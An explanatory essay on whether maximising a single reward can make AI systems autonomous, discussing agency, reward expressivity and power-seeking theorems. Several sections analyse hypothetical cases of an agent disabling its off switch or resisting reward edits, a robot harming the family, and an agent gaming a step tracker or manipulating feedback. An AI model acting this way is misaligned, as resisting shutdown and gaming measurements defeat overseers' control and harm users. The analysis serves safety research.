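# Can reward maximisation alone produce autonomy in AI systems?

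## What reward, agency and autonomy mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the system receives after it acts. Programs trained this way have reached championship level at Go and chess, and companies use a version of the method, with rewards based on human ratings, to train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers often describe the resulting systems as autonomous agents, but researchers disagree about what would make that description true. Some argue that a capable system becomes autonomous by learning to maximise a single reward in a rich enough world. Others argue that autonomy comes from balancing competing drives and reorganising when they conflict. Engineers, philosophers and biologists use the word "autonomy" for different things, and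 much of the dispute depends on which meaning is intended.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, could learn its own cleaning routine. At each moment, its sensors deliver an observation, such as the distance to the nearest wall and the amount of dust under the brush. The cleaner then takes an action, such as driving forward, turning or switching on the suction. The room changes a little, the cleaner receives a new observation and a reward, say one point for every gram of dust collected, and the loop repeats. The cleaner's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. At first, the policy is close to random. When a series of actions brings in more reward than usual, the learning procedure makes those actions more likely in similar situations. After a few weeks, the cleaner heads for the dining table first because crumbs collect there.

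In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) write this loop as two functions. The agent is Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Aₜ is the action at time t and Hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to then. The environment is Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), which produces the next observation from the history, the latest action and a source of randomness, η. The reward Rₜ is a special observation, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. Only the part that makes decisions counts as the agent. The body, battery and sensors belong to the environment, as does the reward signal, so the formalism places the standard of success outside the agent.

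What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the cleaner has only enough charge left to clean one more patch of floor. The rug beside it holds 2 grams of dust, which it can collect at the next step. The kitchen holds 5 grams but is three steps away, so the cleaner would collect that dust at the fourth step. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen is worth 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6, compared with 2 for the rug, so the cleaner should go to the kitchen. With γ = 0.7, the kitchen is worth only about 1.7, so the cleaner should clean the rug. The better choice changes even though the dust and the reward per gram stay the same.

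Return also lets a system learn from rare rewards. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, received a reward of 0 at every move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The value of each earlier move came from the return, which included that final reward.

A language model fits the same loop. The prompt is the observation, the answer is the action, and the reward comes from a person's rating or from a second model that predicts such ratings. The difference from the vacuum cleaner is that developers normally freeze the network once training ends, so reward shapes the policy during training but no longer arrives while people use the model.

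### Agency, and why it has no single scale

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals and to adjust those actions according to their results. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper, Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026) attribute some agency even to a sponge larva. It has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to anchor. They also include a robot vacuum that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. They exclude programs that only recognise handwritten digits, because those take no action. Since even such simple things count as agents, what kind of agent something is matters more than whether it is one.

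The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, answers with five dimensions and gives each system a profile across them.

| Dimension | A little of it | A lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks certain states and returns to them after a disturbance (bacteria, chess engines) | Represents the value of outcomes and works out which action leads to the best one |
| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour (all animals, some game-playing programs) | Relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and picks up new goals (cats) |
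| Efficacy | Controls a virtual or physical environment while a human supervises | Acts on the physical world without human help |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Keeps to coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Acts for reasons, which takes beliefs and an ability to reflect on them (humans, perhaps some animals) | No separate higher level |

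For the low level in the top row, Dung borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has goals if ascribing goals to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. A pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. The high level requires what psychologists call goal-directed control, as opposed to habit. A vacuum cleaner that runs on habit drives to the dining table because driving there has earned it points. One with goal-directed control represents the crumbs and the route. Psychologists tell the two apart in animals by making the outcome worthless and observing how the animal behaves. If crumbs stopped earning points, and the cleaner registered the change, the habitual machine would keep driving to the table until enough unrewarded trips had altered its policy, while the goal-directed one could change its behaviour at once.

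The other dimensions depend on goal-directedness. A robot that moved at random would start its own behaviour and affect the world, but Dung would not call it an agent because its movements would serve no purpose. The dimensions can otherwise vary separately, so "A has more agency than B" is literally true only if A at least equals B on all five and exceeds it on at least one. A chatbot that drafts a long plan on request but never starts anything by itself may rank above the vacuum cleaner on planning and below it on autonomy, in which case neither has more agency overall.

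Chai and Railton work with a similar space of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They define autonomy as the ability to exercise the other six more or less without outside control. Dung judged that a bare language model lacks efficacy because it only produces text for a human to act on. Chai and Railton use more recent examples, such as an agent that buys a cinema ticket at a user's request after checking the listings, reading reviews and considering the user's tastes. This agent does act on the world, but its goal still came from the user. Chai and Railton observe that in most AI agents, humans set the end goals and the system forms subgoals and plans, whereas agents in nature also revise their end goals.

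### Four grades of autonomy

*Independent operation* means that a system works for long periods without human help. According to *Fully autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2019), this is the usual sense of autonomy in engineering, and until recently engineers could achieve it only by controlling the conditions in which the system worked. Assembly-line robots, for example, perform delicate tasks reliably because people have carefully prepared their surroundings.

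*Choice of means* requires more, because the system must set its own subgoals to pursue a goal that someone else chose. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls this weak autonomy and thinks many current AI systems have it.

*Choice of ends* means that the system forms or revises final goals that nobody gave it. A final goal is one it pursues for its own sake. This is what philosophers generally mean by autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the full version of Totschnig's argument, uses the old formula for it, to "give oneself the law". A common objection is that no rational machine would do this, because abandoning a final goal works against that goal. Totschnig replies that the objection rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals and values are. Yamada, who calls this grade strong autonomy, sees a more practical obstacle.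 He accepts that maximising value may produce a wide range of intellectual abilities, but he holds that standard reinforcement learning gives the system no way to rebuild its own criteria of evaluation, since designers normally fix the reward in advance.

The remaining grade, *self-maintenance*, comes from biology and means that a system's activity keeps the system itself in existence. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, builds on the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell constantly makes its own proteins and membranes out of what it takes in, and it dies if the process stops. An AI model doesn't make its own parts, and if the power fails, it stops until the data centre's staff restore the supply. This argument is based on how engineers build these systems. Experiments are needed to determine whether an agent with access to software tools might still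 act to keep itself running, but even an agent that did so would not be producing its own parts.

A driverless taxi can have a high degree of independent operation and choice of means without choosing its own ends or maintaining itself. It can carry passengers for hours with no driver, and it picks the route, the lane and the moment to brake, sometimes too quickly to consult anyone. It never chooses its own destination, which the passenger names, and other people charge and repair it. A taxi that was ten times better at finding routes would have a much wider choice of means, but it still couldn't choose where to go.

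A system can also maintain itself without choosing its own goals, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food and away from poison. Heylighen attributes conscious goal-setting, which he calls autotely, only to humans and probably other mammals. So the four grades are not cumulative, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

### Where a single signal might sit

The claim that "a single signal" produces autonomy is ambiguous, because there are three places where such a signal might be found.

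The selection criterion is the measure that decides which organisms or policies survive, and nothing inside the organism needs to represent it. The reward is the number that the learning procedure uses to adjust a policy. Learned motivation is whatever inside the trained system steers its choices. For a language model, the selection criterion might be usefulness to customers, which decides which versions a company keeps. The reward might be a score for each answer. The learned motivation is whatever in the network steers its answers after training, and nobody can infer it from the score.

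Evolution is the clearest case of an agent's motives differing from the criterion that selected them. Natural selection has in effect one criterion, fitness, which covers survival, growth and reproduction. But animals act on motives such as hunger, without computing their fitness. Heylighen calls these motives "vicarious selectors", the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that could poison it. Pain similarly protects against injury, and other systems monitor energy reserves, hydration and stress. These selectors are fallible, since a sweet fruit may be poisonous, and an animal that eats it has followed its motive at the expense of its fitness. Over time natural selection added more selectors and refined the old ones.

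One criterion thus produced many motives. Heylighen makes the stronger claim that the selectors never add up to a single measure of value. He argues from evolutionary theory, not brain recordings, so his argument leaves open whether the motives are combined into one number before the animal acts. An animal can only do one thing at a time, so some mechanism has to determine whether it eats or flees. That mechanism could be a sum of the motives or a competition in which the most urgent need suppresses the others.

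The three places are easy to confuse. Silver and colleagues describe a squirrel as maximising satiation, that is, minimising hunger, and say that other rewards, such as longer survival, less pain or greater reproductive success, would produce similar abilities. Reproductive success is close to the criterion that shaped squirrels over many generations, whereas hunger is a motive that a living squirrel has. Evolution shows that one criterion can produce autonomous creatures, but it took billions of years and produced animals with many inner signals. It does not follow that one reward could do the same for a single machine in training. Nor would finding many motives inside a trained machine prove that its designers had needed many rewards.

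### The two accounts

On the reward account, designers do not need to build autonomy in. Silver and colleagues hypothesise that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to drive the abilities that people associate with intelligence. To extend this hypothesis to autonomy, someone would have to show that training on a single reward signal produces independent operation and choice of means in settings the designers did not prepare. Choice of ends would be harder to show. The training would have to leave the system with final goals that nobody specified, and those goals would have to keep guiding it where they no longer bring reward. The alternative is to argue that choice of ends is only a very flexible choice of means, and that humans have nothing more. Self-maintenance would have to be shown separately, with a machine whose pursuit of reward keeps it in existence.

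The conflict account holds that an agent with several needs cannot serve them all at once. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, proposes that an artificial agent should hold several independent goals that compete for control, as people do, and writes that the interplay among them "is what drives autonomy". A companion paper, *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), describes the result as an unstable equilibrium in which no goal dominates. In the later model of *Creating complex goals: a model to create autonomous agents*, lasting conflict produces new and more abstract goals. Defenders of this account would have to show that several drives differ from one well-designed reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes clear that having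 several drives is not enough, because a fixed formula can combine them into one figure. If water matters more to a thirsty animal, the designer can include thirst in the description of the animal's state. Any real obstacle to using a single reward must therefore lie in the form that a drive takes. Defenders would also have to show that conflict creates new goals, whereas a simpler system would only switch between existing ones. Since designers supply the starting drives here too, the new goals would also have to become ends in their own right, because goals that only served the original drives would give the system only a choice of means.

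## How one reward can give rise to many abilities and subgoals

The reward account grew out of a hypothesis by Silver and colleagues, who all worked at DeepMind, that all the abilities people count as intelligent "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". An ability subserves reward if it helps the agent collect more. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger must still recognise good nuts, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. It needs no separate goal for memory or deception, since a squirrel that lacked either would go hungrier.

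"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward measures cleanliness, perhaps through an occasional human inspection. To earn much reward, the robot has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where they are, predict mess from what people are saying, and encourage young children to make less mess.

On this view, the content of the reward matters little, because the complexity of what an agent must learn comes from the world. Suppose an agent receives +1 whenever it collects a round pebble. It can collect a few just by seeing and grasping them, but to collect as many as possible it may have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or found a corporation that quarries and shapes new pebbles.

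This claim differs from the reward hypothesis, an older idea that rewards can represent all goals. Silver and colleagues' claim concerns the abilities that arise while an agent pursues any one such goal, including abilities that are not rewarded directly. For example, a designer could teach an agent to name objects by rewarding each correct name. Silver and colleagues hypothesise that an agent rewarded for something else would also learn to recognise objects if it needed to know what they were.

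Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero. Earlier Go researchers had split the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, used a different method for each, and struggled to combine them. DeepMind trained AlphaZero only to win. It found new opening sequences, learned to balance influence against territory, and played safe when ahead. The same algorithm learned about piece mobility and king safety when DeepMind applied it to chess. In another project, robots rewarded only for successful grips learned to separate an object from its neighbours and to adjust a poor grasp. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that all these settings are far narrower than the natural world. The results show that one reward can produce several abilities in a board game or a grasping task. The claim that it would also produce language or social intelligence in a richer setting is an extrapolation.

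### The pebble collector's plans

The formula for return makes the pebble example exact. Suppose the agent can pick up one pebble per step by hand, for ever. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its return is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

It could instead spend five steps building a cart, collecting nothing, and then gather three pebbles a step. Those pebbles would be worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 if the gathering started at once, but the delay multiplies that by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which gives 17.7. The agent should build the cart, even though nobody has rewarded it for building anything.

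With γ = 0.5, collecting by hand becomes the better plan. It returns 2, while the cart returns only 0.19 because a five-step delay cuts a pebble's value to about a thirtieth. The two plans return the same amount when 3γ⁵ = 1, or γ ≈ 0.80. An agent with a lower discount factor would never build the cart, however clever it was.

Now suppose the owner plans to switch the agent off after five steps, after which it earns nothing. Collecting by hand until then returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.1. If the agent can disable the switch by giving up the first step's pebble, it can then collect for ever, which returns 0.9 × 10 = 9.

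| Plan | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect by hand for ever | 10 | 2 |
| Build a cart for five steps, then collect three a step | 17.7 | 0.19 |
| Collect by hand until the owner switches it off after five steps | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Disable the switch in the first step, then collect by hand | 9 | 1 |

The far-sighted agent earns more reward by disabling the switch, while the short-sighted one earns more by leaving it alone. Neither has a survival instinct or a fear of death. Staying on and building the cart are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else, in this case earning a reward that depends only on pebbles.

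The result depends on the reward. If the agent lost a point at every step until someone switched it off, running for ever would return −10 and stopping after five steps −4.1, so the agent would do better to let the owner switch it off. The result also depends on what the agent can know. An agent cannot learn about permanent shutdown by experiencing it, so it would need either a model of the world that included the switch or a training process that restarted it many times and adjusted its policy after each short run. These calculations show which plan is best, but a real learner might never find it.

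### Why many rewards favour staying on

The pebble agent might be a special case, chosen because pebbles take time to collect. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how often such behaviour is optimal across all the rewards an agent might have. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it for each state s of the environment:

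POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the highest return any policy could earn starting from s under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The formula averages over many reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into a typical reward per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent receives the same random reward forever, so the dead end's power is 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay where it is or move to one other state and settle there, it can choose the better of two random rewards. The better one averages 2/3, so the starting state's power is 2/3. Having more options therefore gives the agent more power, whatever its rewards turn out to be.

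To define "most reward functions", Turner and colleagues take one reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal in at least as many of these shuffles as the alternative. Imagine that the pebble agent can end up switched off, on the beach or in the quarry, and that the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 points a step in some order. Of the six possible orders, being off is best in the two where it gets the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. With 99 places to settle besides "off", being off would be best in only one shuffle out of a hundred. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man if only the scoring changes and the ghosts and maze stay the same. Dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach, so most scoring rules favour staying alive.

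Turner and colleagues prove this for environments with a finite number of states. The result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. For more short-sighted agents, the proof requires a stricter symmetry, in which the options available after one action include a copy of those available after the other. The proof also gives every shuffle equal weight, but designers do not pick rewards at random. A company would try to choose one of the shuffles that make shutdown acceptable. Turner and colleagues accept this but reply that such rewards may be hard to specify.

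Even within these limits, the theorem does not imply that every step towards power is optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also by Turner, describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, and the second for two-thirds. Gaining power can be a detour, just as a traveller going to the next village has no reason to go to the airport first, even though it offers more destinations.

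The most important limit is that the theorem describes only optimal policies. Turner and colleagues say that the policies training actually produces are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they outperform people. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but leave the proof to later work. Whether trained systems want reward at all is a separate question. The theorem therefore supports the reward account on one point, that pursuing almost any long-term reward can make staying switched on worthwhile. It does not predict how often real systems will try to do so.

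### Acting for reasons and choosing ends

Like the vacuum cleaner, a cart-building agent might act from habit, or it might use a model of the world to compare its future with and without a cart before building one. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that this difference affects what kind of agent it is. Artificial reinforcement learners in general satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, the most basic form. Those that search forward through a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

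By that standard, AlphaZero would be a candidate, because it looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one. An agent that only repeated whatever had been rewarded before would remain a minimal agent, even if it collected more pebbles. Butlin's condition is about how a system selects its actions, so the size of the reward and the range of abilities don't determine whether a system meets it. The condition also fits the off-switch case, since an agent with a suitable model could take the owner's plan into account without having experienced a shutdown.

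An agent can act for reasons without choosing its ends. The cart matters to the agent only because of the pebbles, so if someone gave it a faster machine, it should abandon the cart at once. Likewise, if it could earn more reward by letting the owner switch it off, it should stop resisting. In both cases the agent chooses only the means and never reconsiders whether to pursue the pebble reward.

Sripada's 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* argues that a reward-maximising agent cannot review its own reward function. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes may choose grapes by accident, or because it has not yet learned which path leads to cheese. But if it knows the paths and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. Learning uses the reward function to correct the agent's estimates of which actions are valuable, so it gives the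 agent no reason to change the reward function itself. A designer could add a second process that learns the reward function, but would then have to supply a standard for that process too. Making the world larger or adding random choices would not let the agent review its reward function either.

Sripada does allow for something that looks like a new final goal. A child with an inborn liking for time with family and for displays of athletic skill may grow attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, which then becomes a source of reward. The inborn liking is the basis for the attachment, though the child's surroundings determine the team. A reinforcement learner could similarly come to value things that its designers never listed. Whether that counts as choosing an end depends on how far the attachment can drift from its basis, and Sripada thinks the basis stays fixed. His argument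 depends on the assumption that a trained agent's aims are whatever its reward function specifies. If training can leave a system with other aims, the fixed reward function may not constrain the trained system, even though it constrains the training.

### Is the hypothesis too vague to test?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the reward-is-enough thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He mainly objects that it is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. He adds that anyone can invent a reward after the fact for any behaviour, as some biologists did when they explained Aztec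 human sacrifice as a solution to a meat shortage. A shortage would have led people to share the meat more widely, but only some privileged people ate it.

The best reply to this objection is that it applies fully to only one of the two claims Silver and colleagues make. Their claim that intelligence "can be understood" as serving reward is hard to refute, because almost any behaviour fits some reward. But they also conjecture that powerful reinforcement learners placed in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. Researchers could test this prediction by training several agents on unrelated rewards in the same rich world and checking whether similar abilities appeared. They could also remove the need for an ability, for example by making every nut impossible to steal, and check whether agents stopped learning to bluff.

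Even so, the conjecture is hard to refute. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. If an agent failed to develop language, a defender could always blame a poor algorithm or an environment that was too simple. Roitblat's objection therefore still has force until someone says in advance what counts as a powerful agent and a complex environment.

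Roitblat also argues that reward can select among behaviours but cannot create them. A mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero learned to play well, but its designers gave it the rules, a way to search through moves, and a network that assigns a probability to each move from a given board position. It could not have learned Monopoly, let alone decided to play something else.

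Reward can only work on actions that already exist, but it can favour combinations that nobody designed. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the legal moves, for example, and AlphaZero developed new opening sequences through training. Silver and colleagues also accept that some knowledge must be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything. A reader of Roitblat's article argues that survival and reproduction themselves shaped such built-in mechanisms. For an artificial agent, though, human designers usually provide that starting point. "Reward is enough" then means that reward is enough given a suitable body, a learning algorithm and a world, which is a weaker claim than the slogan suggests.

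### The robot that removes the mess-makers

Silver and colleagues infer that a kitchen robot maximising cleanliness must learn to handle utensils and to encourage children to be tidy. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022), who worked in AI research at JPMorgan Chase, answers that the robot could instead keep the kitchen clean permanently by destroying everything that makes a mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family.

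This example is a weaker argument against the emergence of abilities than Glukhov intends. A robot that carried out such a plan would still need perception, movement and planning, and it would be pursuing one reward effectively, though harmfully. The example does show that "must" is wrong, because a reward requires only the abilities needed for the best way to obtain it. If removing the children takes less effort than persuading them, the robot never needs to learn persuasion. The short-sighted pebble collector is a milder case, since it never needs to learn carpentry.

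Glukhov's next argument is harder to answer. He argues that a person must add constraints to prevent the disaster and revise them whenever the household changes, such as when it gains a parakeet or a toddler, and that a robot needs more constraints the more it can do. The pebble example supports this. Suppose the designer deducts five pebbles for disabling the off switch. With γ = 0.9, disabling it and collecting by hand now returns 9 − 5 = 4, slightly less than the 4.1 for leaving it alone, so the penalty works. But an agent that can also build the cart would disable the switch, spend five steps building, and then collect three pebbles a step. That returns 0.9⁶ × 30 − 5, or about 10.9. The penalty fails because the agent has learned a new skill, even though its reward has not changed.

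Defenders can reply that the constraints belong in the reward. Silver and colleagues say that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives and can include human feedback for goals people cannot spell out. A robot could lose points for frightening the children and gain them when the family was satisfied. Glukhov anticipates this reply and says that it brings an intelligent human back into the system, because someone has to decide how to weigh a clean floor against a frightened child. His point does not refute the claim about abilities, but it matters for autonomy because the robot can find its own way to balance the objectives only after someone else has set their relative importance.

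He also doubts that reward maximisation describes human behaviour. Most founders of innovative companies can expect little or no financial gain, and few start enough companies to learn the odds by trial and error. Counting "personal fulfilment" as part of their reward would save the theory, but would also make it consistent with any behaviour. Glukhov and Roitblat agree on this point. Defenders of the theory can again reply by dropping the claim that all behaviour already maximises some reward and defending only the prediction about what artificial learners will do.

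### One reward made of many measurements

In "The Era of Experience" (2025), a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, Silver and Sutton return to the subject and argue that the next generation of AI agents will learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. Crouse (2025) reports in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* that they see this as the path to superhuman intelligence. Silver and Sutton repeat the argument that a single simple signal might be enough for broad intelligence, but they concede that an agent pursuing one fixed signal does not look like a general-purpose assistant that users can steer.

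Their proposal keeps the single number but builds it from measurements of the world, such as heart rate, exam results, profit and energy consumption. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input, select the relevant measurements and combine them into one reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For one who wants to learn Spanish, it might be a score in a Spanish exam. While the agent maximised the current reward, the network would revise that reward to increase the user's reported satisfaction.

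The flexible reward answers part of Glukhov's complaint, since the designer's initial trade-offs can change. But the agent still does not choose its own goals. Silver and Sutton want people to be able to steer the system towards whatever they wish, so the flexible reward is meant to make the agent follow the user's goals more closely.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will probably be of this kind but denies that the plan would make it steerable. The first problem is that the reward depends on measurements the agent can manipulate. Suppose the fitness reward is one point per thousand recorded steps plus one point per hour of recorded sleep. A user who walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for seven hours earns the agent 15 points. If the agent straps the step tracker to a paint-shaking machine and records 100,000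 steps, it earns 100 points from steps alone. It might also force the user to exercise endlessly and stop them from turning the agent off. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent earns the reward as written in a way the designer never wanted.

Silver answers that the upper level would correct such behaviour. If an agent started to cause distress, the upper level would detect the signs and change the combination. Byrnes replies that choosing among many reward functions does not help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour when an agent maximises them well enough. Making human satisfaction the overall reward would not solve the problem, because an agent could then gain by pressuring or manipulating the person who gives the feedback.

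Developers already fix such faults by switching the agent off, editing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, then to fail once an agent can plan around the people who would edit its reward. He applies the same reasoning to a change of reward as to the off switch. A pebble collector that expects its owner to start rewarding shells has a reason to interfere, because a future spent collecting shells has no value under its current reward.

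Byrnes argues from how such algorithms work and offers no experiment with the system that Silver and Sutton describe. His argument also requires an agent that plans far ahead, understands its own training and has some means of resisting. He exempts current language models from the worst of his criticism because he thinks they get most of their behaviour from human text and comparatively little from reward. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody has found one yet. His criticism relies on the claim about abilities, since an agent that outwits its developers must have become very capable by maximising reward.

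Language models are also a poor test of whether reward is enough, because they learn from human text. A model that plans or persuades well may have learned those skills by imitation before it received any reward. A cleaner test would need an agent that learned from reward with no human examples. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting this through reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Sequoia is an investor in the company, so its claim that Silver is already "proving" the approach needs support from independent results.

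## Which goals a single number can express

The pebble collector and the kitchen robot both start with a reward that somebody has already written down. These examples don't show whether a reward can represent every goal a person might want an agent to have. Richard Sutton, later a co-author of "The Era of Experience", proposed in his reward hypothesis that it can. He argued that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives, where "expected" means averaged over possible outcomes according to their probability. If the hypothesis were false, designers could not convey some goals to an agent through one reward, however rich its world.

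In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence, and the preferences it stands for to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and doubling every reward leaves the agent with the same goal. Other small changes do alter the goal. Suppose a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours adds a reward for beating the previous day's time. The best way to collect this reward is to alternate slow and fast days. If the runner also loses points for getting slower, the gains and losses cancel and the original goal stays the same.

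### Five conditions on preferences

In 2023, Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They first made four assumptions about what its words mean:

1. A goal is a set of preferences between histories of observations and actions, or between gambles over such histories.
2. One policy is better than another if, from some moment on, the histories it produces are always at least as good.
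3. Maximising reward means comparing policies in the same way by their expected return, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.
4. The hypothesis is true if, for any goal, some reward and discount factor rank all policies as the goal does.

Their theorem concerns Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the agent's latest experience. One point per gram of dust is a Markov reward. A bonus for having visited every room is not, unless the vacuum cleaner's observations include a list of the rooms it has visited. Under the four assumptions, a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

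- *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the banana.
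- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which gives the value of a history the same form as the return:

value of (step, then history) = reward for the step + γ × value of the history

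Suppose an evening at the cinema is worth 10 points more than a concert, and the bus ride into town has a discount factor γ of 0.9. With the ride included, the cinema is worth 9 points more. A different ride might shrink the gap further, but no ride could make the concert worth more than the cinema.

A goal that satisfies only the first four axioms can still be expressed by a single number. Each whole history then has a value, and the reward for a step can be how much that step raises the value of the history so far. Without the fifth axiom, which allows the reward to be independent of the past, this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so the agent or its trainer might need to remember all of it.

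Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor refute Sutton's hypothesis. Psychologists have shown that people often violate the first four axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person may pursue a coherent goal badly. This reply helps only if people's goals are coherent even when their behaviour is not, which the theorem does not show.

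### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through reward. The task can take three forms. Alice might divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She might rank policies from better to worse, leaving some pairs unranked. Or she might rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. She might, for example, prefer reaching the goal safely within thirty steps to reaching a halfway point within twenty.

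For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In a simplified version of their main example, a robot visits room A and then room B, and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants it to press a different colour in each room, in either order. The robot observes only which room it is in.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red in A, blue in B | Yes | A(red) + B(blue) |
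| Blue in A, red in B | Yes | A(blue) + B(red) |
| Red in both | No | A(red) + B(red) |
| Blue in both | No | A(blue) + B(blue) |

The two acceptable returns have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair contains each of the four rewards once. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn higher returns than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses. Discounting doesn't help, since it shrinks both rewards in room B equally.

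This task violates the fifth axiom, which says that a first step can only shrink the difference in value between later choices, not reverse it. Pressing red in room A makes blue the better choice in room B, and pressing blue makes red better. If the robot can observe which button it pressed in room A, Alice can solve the problem by giving it a point for pressing the other colour in room B. The same problem arises when a robot on a grid must keep moving in one direction, whichever it chooses, but observes only its position.

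Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward can capture a task. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights measure how often the policy takes each action in each state. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Compute these weights for every acceptable policy, and for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action.
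2. Search for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and leave the others behind by at least a margin, ε.
3. Make ε as large as possible. If it is above zero, output the rewards. Otherwise report that none exist.

In the button example, the equal totals force ε to zero. The algorithm runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), but it needs a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues ran it on random tasks, 200 per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward, and the share of tasks that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

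"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who cannot predict where an independent agent will work may therefore be unable to choose the right reward in advance.

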